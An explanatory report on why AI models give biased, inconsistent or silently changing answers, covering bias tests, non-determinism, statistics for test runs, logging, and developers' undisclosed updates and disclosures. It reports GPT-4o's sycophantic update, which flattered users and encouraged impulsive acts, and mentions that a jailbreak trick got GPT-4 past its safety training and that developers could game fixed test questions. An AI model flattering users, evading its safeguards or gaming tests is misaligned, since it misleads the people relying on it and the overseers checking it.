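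The three standards suit different uses. For names on résumés, equal treatment is the easiest standard to defend, because a name has nothing to do with the work. A low selection-rate ratio is a reason to investigate but proves nothing by itself. For questions of law, history or medicine, an accurate answer may have to differ between groups. Similarly, if a tenant who uses a wheelchair asks a housing association's assistant which flats would suit her, she should not get the same list as everyone else.

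### What debiasing achieves

Developers have had the most success reducing the biases that people look for. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using human feedback. GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably when asked about them directly, but its stereotypes about speakers of African American English did not change significantly. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

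Letting a model reason before it answers reduces measured implicit bias in some models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated Bai and colleagues' word test with and without reasoning. With reasoning, Claude's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.413 to 0.130, though this compared two different models. Gemini's and Llama's scores barely changed. A deployer therefore cannot assume that turning on reasoning will reduce bias. The tests also measured word associations, not decisions about people.

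Direct training against dialect bias has had partial success. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to rate a tweet the same in either dialect on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap narrowed for several traits when the model rated one tweet at a time. The improvement was inconsistent when it rated two tweets side by side, where bias had been greatest before training. Asking the model to avoid bias helped in most cases, but the effect varied from run to run.

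An employer that ranks applicants against each other should test the system on rankings, because a good result on individual scores may not carry over. It could also remove names and pronouns from résumés before giving them to the model. In Keita and colleagues' smaller test, however, the name, title and pronouns accounted for only about a third to three-fifths of the salary gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The rest came from the descriptive words, which would remain.

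## Why does the same question get different answers?

A system can also treat two people differently for reasons unrelated to who they are. If one tenant reads "28 days" and another reads "seven days", the software may have picked different words by chance (called sampling), the computer may have rounded its arithmetic differently, or the tenants may have worded the question differently.

Sampling and rounding can make a system give different answers to the same prompt, which is called non-determinism. Sensitivity to wording is a separate problem, because a system that always answers the same prompt the same way can still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Anyone testing for bias has to measure all three effects. If changing only the name in a prompt changes the answer, the difference means little until the tester knows how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

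### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a text model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *p*ᵢ is the probability of picking it, and the sum runs over all the tokens. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the scores matter. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores and a high one shrinks them. Suppose that only three tokens could come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

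| Temperature | Token scoring 2 | Token scoring 1 | Token scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The formula is undefined at *T* = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software handles that setting by always choosing the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

Temperature has a large effect on how often the text changes. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of 0.7, the number of distinct answers from gpt-4o-mini was 98.7% of the number of runs. At 0 it was 24%, or roughly seven different texts in 30 runs. The measure counts any change of wording as a new answer, so it doesn't show how often the advice changed.

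Deployers can't always choose the temperature. The setting has no effect on Claude 5 Sonnet, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so a company whose software still requests a temperature of 0 may wrongly believe it has switched sampling off. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the providers' default settings for every reasoning model they tested because those models offered no temperature control.

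### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same question ought to get the same answer. It often doesn't, because of the way computers add. A computer stores a number like 0.1 or 10²⁰ with a limited count of digits, and when it adds a tiny number to a huge one, the tiny number disappears. The order of the additions therefore matters:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

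0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A model's scores come from very long sums, and adding the numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on one graphics chip, gives exactly the same result each time. The paper rejects many engineers' assumption that the order varied because the chip does many additions at once and combines them as they finish.

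The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches to save time, and more requests make a bigger batch. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a chip with one request in the batch splits a sum between two cores and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, there is enough work to give each core whole sums, so the chip computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. This change in order makes the scores slightly different.

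From the host's perspective, the process isn't random, because the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But a customer can't know or control what other customers are asking when she sends her own request.

Usually the change is harmless because one token is well ahead of the rest, but it matters when two are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single switch can change the rest of the answer.

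Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, and Thinking Machines did not count how many answers differed in substance.

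Yuan and colleagues tested the accuracy of four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME'24, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so this amounts to fewer than three of them. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The two models that did not reason at length had standard deviations below 2 points on both tests.

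Reasoning models are probably more prone to giving different answers to the same question because they write so much before answering, which creates more points where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. Changing the hardware or batch size could also change the length of an answer by up to about 9,000 tokens, which affects what a customer pays.

### What repeatable answers cost

Yuan and colleagues reduced the problem by storing numbers with more digits. Over 90% of one model's outputs on the 500-problem test diverged between set-ups when it used the common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% when it used a 32-bit format. The 32-bit format doubles memory use and running time.

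Thinking Machines instead rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property known as batch invariance. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the new routines and 42 seconds after some tuning.

Two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted batch invariance, but few services seem to switch it on. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, wrote in January that deterministic operation was "largely confined to debugging and verification", probably because it is slower. In their tests, SGLang handled 24–36% less text in its deterministic mode, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. The slowdown also affects customers who didn't ask for repeatable answers. When one request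 out of 11 needed them, the whole batch ran 56% slower.

Newer designs slow the model much less. LLM-42 writes at full speed, then recomputes short stretches in a fixed order and discards any tokens that don't match. When one request in 11 needed a repeatable answer, it ran within 3% of normal speed. CoRun fills the empty places in a batch with dummy entries so that the batch size stays constant while the model writes, and it handled 15–324% more text than batch-invariant methods. A host could therefore offer repeatable answers to the few customers who need them, such as auditors, without slowing everyone else. Both teams tested open models on their own servers, so the housing association would benefit only if its host installed something similar.

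### Small changes in wording

None of these fixes helps a tenant whose wording happens to produce a bad answer. Nicholson kept the temperature at 0 and made minor changes to the prompts, such as using synonyms. Distinct answers rose from 24% to 57% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and from 9% to 27% for a small Llama model.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents on web research and customer service tasks. They paraphrased each task's instructions five ways, much as "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". Rephrasing reduced some models' accuracy much more than others'. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool returning an error, but many still had trouble with rephrased requests. The latest models were modestly better.

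For a deployer, differences in wording probably matter more than variation between answers to the same wording, since tenants rarely type the same sentence twice. The association can separate the two by sending one wording 100 times and then 100 paraphrases once each. If two of the repeats and 15 of the paraphrases got a wrong notice period, wording would explain most of the errors, and lowering the temperature would do little to reduce them.

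### Agents

Each step an agent takes depends on the last, so small differences have more chances to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents using three open models in 12 set-ups. They ran each set-up ten times on the same 500 software problems, for a total of 60,000 runs. In each set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the spread, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

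Developers often announce improvements of two or three points based on a single run, but differences that small may be luck. The same is true of one-point gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

The same agent can also finish a task on one run and fail to finish it on another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied the instructions, the model and the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished and others did not.

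The model is only one source of variation between answers. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists others, including ambiguous tasks, tools that fail, outside services that limit requests, and scoring rules that accept approximate matches. An overseer who blames the model for every change between runs could miss an unreliable search tool.

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five runs are enough to compare configurations reliably. That is sensible for estimating average performance, but five runs are far too few for finding rare failures.

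### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong notice period in 1% of conversations. Each test run has a 99% chance of looking fine, so the chance that 100 independent runs all look fine is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If an assistant answers a tenant's question wrongly 1% of the time, more than a third of testers who ran 100 trials would report no failures. If the assistant then handled 10,000 such questions, about 100 tenants would get the wrong answer.

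A tester who sees no failures can still put a limit on the failure rate. Let *p* be the true rate and *n* the number of runs. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Runs without a failure | Chance of missing a 1% failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
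|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | About 15% |
| 100 | 37% | About 3% |
| 300 | 5% | About 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | About 0.3% |

Twenty runs may be enough to show that answers vary, but they are poor evidence that a dangerous answer never appears. Confirming a very low failure rate through repeated runs is impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by trial alone would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

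The arithmetic depends on the runs being independent and resembling real use. At temperature 0, variation depends partly on how busy the server is, so 100 runs on a quiet night might all use similar batch sizes and repeat one another. Spreading them over a working week would be safer. The bound also applies only to the questions in the test. A hundred clean answers about lodgers don't show how the model handles rent arrears, and they are much less useful as evidence if the developer changes the model.

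*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers do extra runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly, and that they set minimum acceptable results before they start. Setting these beforehand is particularly useful when outputs vary, because a company that fails a test could otherwise repeat it until it passed.

### Reproducibility as evidence

When an ordinary program goes wrong, an engineer tries to reproduce the fault. This works less well with generative AI models. Suppose the lodger complains, and an investigator types the tenant's question into the assistant. If it answers "28 days", the tenant may still be telling the truth about what she read. If it answers "seven days", the investigator knows that the system can make this mistake, but not whether it did so that evening.

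Reruns can estimate how often an error occurs, but an investigator needs a record from the time to find out what the assistant told one tenant. Without that record, an expert whom a court asks to reproduce the fault may be unable to confirm or refute it, whatever the law requires as proof of a defect. Auditors have a milder version of this problem, since two careful teams can test the same system and report different scores. They can at least publish the number of runs and how much the results varied.

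How much an investigator can recover depends on what each company logged:

| Record | Who can keep it | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Question, earlier messages, answer and time | Deployer | Establish what the tenant read |
| System prompt, retrieved passages and tool results | Deployer | Check whether the model received the right rule |
| Model version, temperature and other request settings | Deployer and host | Rerun the question under similar conditions and estimate the error rate |
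| Random seed, hardware, software and numerical settings | Mostly the host | Replay the answer exactly, if the server supports it |

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in sampling. Even with the seed, Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only when the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work between chips are also the same. To reproduce an output from an ordinary server, an investigator would also need the other requests in the batch, which the host could hardly hand over without exposing other customers' conversations.

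Commercial services have offered less. In 2023 guidance, OpenAI said customers could set a seed and would receive a "fingerprint" identifying its server configuration, but it promised only a best effort at repeating an answer. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warned that outputs could differ even when the seed and fingerprint matched. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the company has since marked the seed as outdated in one interface and left it out of a newer one. The fingerprint would still be worth logging wherever a host supplies it, because investigators can tell from a change in it that a rerun is using a different set-up.

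Logs can also have gaps that the deployer doesn't notice. Claude Opus 5.5 always generates reasoning before it answers, but according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, its responses omit the text of that reasoning by default. They also omit the short notes the model writes between tool calls unless the deployer changes a setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* asks testers to report how complete each run's record is.

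An investigator who can replay a model's answer can look for the cause of an error by changing one thing at a time. If the error disappears when she removes an outdated passage from the input, she has good evidence that the passage contributed to it. O'Neill (2026), in *Grounded Inference*, argues that even perfect replay would leave the cause unexplained, because nobody can trace the path from input to output as they could in ordinary code. This is right about a single replay, which only reproduces the error.

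She can do something similar without exact replay, but she needs more runs. If the assistant says "seven days" in 40 of 200 runs with the passage and in two of 200 without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. She also needs the full input from the second row of the table, which the association can store without anyone's help. This makes the full input the second most valuable thing for a deployer to log, after the conversation itself.

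### When variation is useful

Removing all variation would have drawbacks besides slowing the model down. Someone who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones. Randomness can also help a model solve problems. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, one coding model solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at 0.2 and 0, so the benefit isn't universal.

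Repeated attempts can make good use of variation. The same researchers estimated how often their agents would succeed in five tries:

| Agent's model | Solved on an average try | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

A programmer who can run automatic tests on each attempt may get close to the success rates in the middle column. A tenant who asks once and acts on the answer faces the average rate. For a company that needs the agent to work every time, the relevant figure is in the last column, where DeepSWE-preview scored less than half its average. Disagreement between attempts is also informative, which is why abstaining when two answers differ cut wrong answers on factual questions.

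An agent can be consistent and still be wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1. The researchers designed the score this way to measure consistency separately from accuracy, but a buyer who saw only the consistency score could choose a system that never works.

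Suppose the assistant's answer depends on one token, and the model gives "28" a probability of 70% and "seven" 30%. Greedy decoding would then almost always produce the right answer. If the probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would give the wrong answer to almost all tenants instead of 70% of them. A single test would expose that error, whereas an error in one conversation out of 1,000 harms fewer people but can go unnoticed through months of checking.

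The association doesn't have to accept either kind of error for a fact like a notice period. O'Neill recommends using ordinary software for any task that fixed rules can handle. The assistant could recognise that the question is about lodgers, and a simple program could then copy the number of days from the handbook. The assistant might still misread an oddly worded question, but it could no longer change 28 days to seven by chance.

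## Does the model behind a service stay the same?

Random variation affects even a system that nobody has changed. Companies also change their systems, often without telling the people who depend on them. A customer who sees a new error needs to know which caused it, because the remedies differ.

### What can change under one name

A developer can replace a model's weights after further training. A host can compress the weights by storing each number with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the number format it used for each model. Answers can also change when a company edits the system prompt, filters or routing, or shortens the model's reasoning. A developer can also retire a model and send its traffic to a successor.

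How much these changes affect customers depends partly on the model name their software uses. An alias is a name that the developer can point to a newer model at any time. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for nineteen months and pointed it to ten documented releases during that time. A snapshot, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, is supposed to stay fixed. But even a name with a version number can act as an alias. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, according to Facchini, and disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

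A snapshot also keeps less constant than customers might expect. Facchini read six companies' policies and found that Anthropic made the firmest promise to keep a pinned version the same. Even that promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter but the same weights.

### The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions

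*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

The drop in the code score came from formatting. The June version put triple quotation marks around its code, probably so that chat windows would display it neatly, and the automatic judge rejected any program that contained them. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the original paper had not checked whether the code itself was correct. Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in a revised version, and GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

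The mathematics test had a different flaw, which was that all 500 of its numbers were prime. When the critics tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The model's usual guess had changed, and this looked like a collapse in accuracy because the original test contained only primes.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% above. Their figures imply that the March version recognised about 70% of the composites, so it was not always answering "prime". But their composites, unlike the critics', included numbers with small factors, and the March version could probably spot an even number without being able to do the harder calculation.

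The critics distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a given prompt). They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but they accept that a change in behaviour can break a product just as badly. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have failed in June even though the code had improved.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some errors and made new ones. A deployer who had approved particular answers in March would have needed to check them again.

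The study is weaker evidence of secrecy, because OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

### What went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked useful on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

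OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April it had seen the problem. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In less than a week, users had talked to the old model, the new one, a patched one and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

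Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 came from infrastructure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code.
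- New code for picking tokens exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

Once the routing error sent a message to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. The error rate also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but affecting less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

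Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual complaints. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, first reported that the company had identified the causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first bug.

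InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar case involving three changes to Claude Code. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. According to Fortune (2026), subscribers to some versions of Claude could not change that default. On 26 March, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions, which Anthropic said made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 16 April, a new instruction to be brief made the code Claude wrote worse. Anthropic wrote that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

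None of these three changes affected the weights or the API, so a researcher testing the model through the API would have found nothing wrong, even though the users' complaints were justified. The companies wrote these accounts themselves after public complaints, so the accounts can't show how many other changes went unnoticed.

### What developers disclose about updates

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which has 29 questions about how nine developers disclose changes and four more about seven hosts. The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Eight of the nine keep a public changelog, but fewer than half describe changes in the behaviour of an existing model. Only two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

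Seven developers publish numerical safety results, but outsiders cannot link any of those results to the answers they receive. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not specify whether either is gpt-5-2025-08-07, a snapshot offered through the API. Anthropic comes closest to making the link possible because it names a fixed version in its evaluation, but customers still cannot verify that the same weights, prompt and filters produced their answers.

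Hosts can identify model versions more precisely. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployment's files that changes if any file changes. An auditor can record the hash and later request the same version, although she still has to trust the host to run that version.

An outsider could try to fill the gap by testing the service, but six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in their terms. Cohere bans benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products that could cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

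One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The totals also combine very different things. Cohere came second with 22 points despite its ban on benchmarking, so the individual answers are more useful than the ranking. A low score means public evidence is missing, which does not prove misconduct.

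### How long a bias audit stays true

Since July 2023, New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of hiring tools. Facchini tested how well an audit's results hold over about a year, using venture-funding decisions. Models from five developers were given a startup pitch and prompted to decide whether to invest and how much, with only the founder's name and university varied. The audit ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and used 248,400 API calls.

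All 16 runs favoured founders from elite universities, but the size of the preference changed. Only one of the original models, a snapshot of GPT-4.1, was still available under its 2025 name. Given identical prompts, it gave these founders an average of €16,950 more in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Facchini measured nine effects for this model, including those of gender and origin, and together they had changed by more than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.005).

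No single effect passed the strictest test, and Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or the way it ran. The preference for elite founders moved ten times as much over the year as in the following five weeks, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation. But each model had only one such repeat, too few to measure that variation well.

Models also disappear, which is stronger evidence against relying on a year-old audit. Of the four models in the 2025 audit, two were retired within a year and a third was no longer available through the same service. The DeepSeek model's replacement showed a different pattern of bias. The gap in how often it funded elite and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts it gave to those it funded shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported that bias had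 fallen.

Companies' promises of notice also fall short of a year:

| Company | Notice it says it will give before retirement | Notice it gave in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Its model was still in service |
| Together AI, as host | 2–3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
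| Google | None stated for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the public contracts guarantees a stable model.

An elite degree is not a protected characteristic, and there may be sound economic reasons to value one. The study also tested models directly, without the software around them in a hiring product. It therefore doesn't show how quickly New York's audits go out of date, but it suggests that an employer should check whether it is still using the model it audited.

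### How to detect a change from outside

Suppose the housing association tests its assistant on 200 questions in March and gets 90% right, then gets 85% right on 200 similar questions in June. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is:

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The 5-point fall is about 1.5 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. With 1,000 questions each time, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Asking the same questions both times usually makes the test more sensitive, because differences in their difficulty cancel out.

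The formula can understate ordinary variation, for example if a busy server affects many answers at once. The association therefore needs a baseline, which it can get by testing the same version twice. Chen and colleagues did this with opinion questions. Between the March and June 2023 versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness explains only a small part of the difference.

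*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds two checks. The first is to deliberately change a model by a known amount and see whether the test detects the change. The second is to report, when the test finds no change, how large a change it could have missed.

Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The resulting shift was concentrated in certain kinds of question, so an overall score could have hidden it. With reasoning switched off, one model's answers changed steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. When the same model reasoned first, its answers barely changed, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. A deployer should therefore record the reasoning setting and test the model with reasoning on and off.

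Outsiders can also monitor a service continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested a single token every hour from 189 API services and recorded the returned probabilities. The researchers compared each set of 24 readings with the next and flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. The threshold has to be strict because an hourly monitor makes 8,760 comparisons a year, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms. In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven companies. When asked, two hosts declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

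Many services do not reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way to detect model changes without them, by searching for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely. On these prompts, a small change to the model can noticeably shift how often each token appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that relies only on outputs.

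A deployer cannot tell from such monitors whether a change matters. They could raise an alarm over a harmless switch of hardware, yet miss a new filter that blocks questions about eviction if it doesn't affect responses to the test prompts.

The cause can be just as hard to establish. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a GPT-4o snapshot to judge another model's work. The judge's preferences had a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero effect in all eight in June. Liu concluded that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it. But the effect returned on 27 June, when Liu repeated the experiment through a different reseller. A fault at the first reseller or in the experiment's own software could also explain the zeros.

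### Triggers, version records and regression tests

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would tie a developer's duties to the kind of change in a service. A large shift in ability, or in how often a model refuses dangerous requests, would require a new safety evaluation. Measurable drift in ordinary answers would require updated documentation. Developers would have to log edits to prompts, filters, routers and similar components within a fixed period. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark services in good faith.

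Nobody has settled the thresholds. Developers could also keep results steady on the official test questions while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or keeping some secret, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Facchini proposes that audits expire when the model changes instead of on a fixed date. Every response would identify the version that produced it, and a retirement notice, redirect or changed server fingerprint would trigger a new audit. This is more sensible than a yearly audit alone, but it depends on developers reporting changes honestly. A regulator would also need to exempt trivial edits, or employers could have to commission audits constantly. Also keeping the annual audit would help with changes that nobody reports.

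A deployer can do some of this without new rules. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends writing down what the system must do, grouping tests by type of risk, and blocking an update that fails any group. The housing association might require the emergency number in every answer about a gas leak. An update that left the number out would then be blocked, even if it did well on other questions.

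Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models. They found formatting errors that an overall score could have hidden. In one case, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and one that failed a test the next. The researchers suspect a silent update, but with three to five runs per prompt, random variation is also plausible. The method is also limited in practice because a deployer can block an update only if the old version is still available. If the developer has already moved an alias to the new version, the association can only switch to another model, change its prompt or take the assistant offline.

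### The case for fast, unannounced fixes

Developers have good reasons to change a live system quickly. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from its sycophantic update by editing a system prompt on a Sunday night, and a compulsory notice period would have delayed that fix. Updates can also make a model safer. When Chen and colleagues used a well-known trick for getting round safety training, GPT-4 directly answered 78% of sensitive questions in March 2023 and 31% in June. Customers who stayed on the March snapshot would have kept the more vulnerable version. Announcing the details of a new filter could also help attackers evade it.

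Other reasons mainly concern the companies' own interests. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to object that disclosure rules would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their flexibility. The objection is partly fair, because a large service may change its infrastructure very often and most changes will not affect the answers.

These arguments justify making a change before telling customers, but not keeping it secret afterwards. A developer could fix a fault at once and then publish when it made the change, which versions were affected and what type of component it changed, while withholding details that would help an attacker. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. With a dated notice, the housing association would know when to repeat its tests.

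## What do developers disclose about their data and models?

Outsiders cannot inspect most training data or see most changes to a live system, so they depend largely on documents that developers write about their own work. Researchers proposed the main formats for these documents in 2018, and governments have since required some disclosure.

### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that the creators of a dataset supply a datasheet explaining why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. Electronics manufacturers already do this for each component, giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the extra questions for data about people, such as whether the creators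 got the data directly from those people and whether those people knew about the collection.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A data statement covers the reasons for choosing the texts, the variety of language, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the demographics of the speakers and of the annotators who labelled the text. A dataset labelled only "English" could contain almost no African American English, and a data statement would make that visible.

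A model card describes a trained model. Before model cards, people compared models mainly by their performance on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups and conditions, and to state the model's version and intended uses.

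| Document | Field | Failure it can help to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Composition, including subpopulations | Groups that are rare or missing in the data |
| Datasheet | Collection process | Data taken without people's knowledge |
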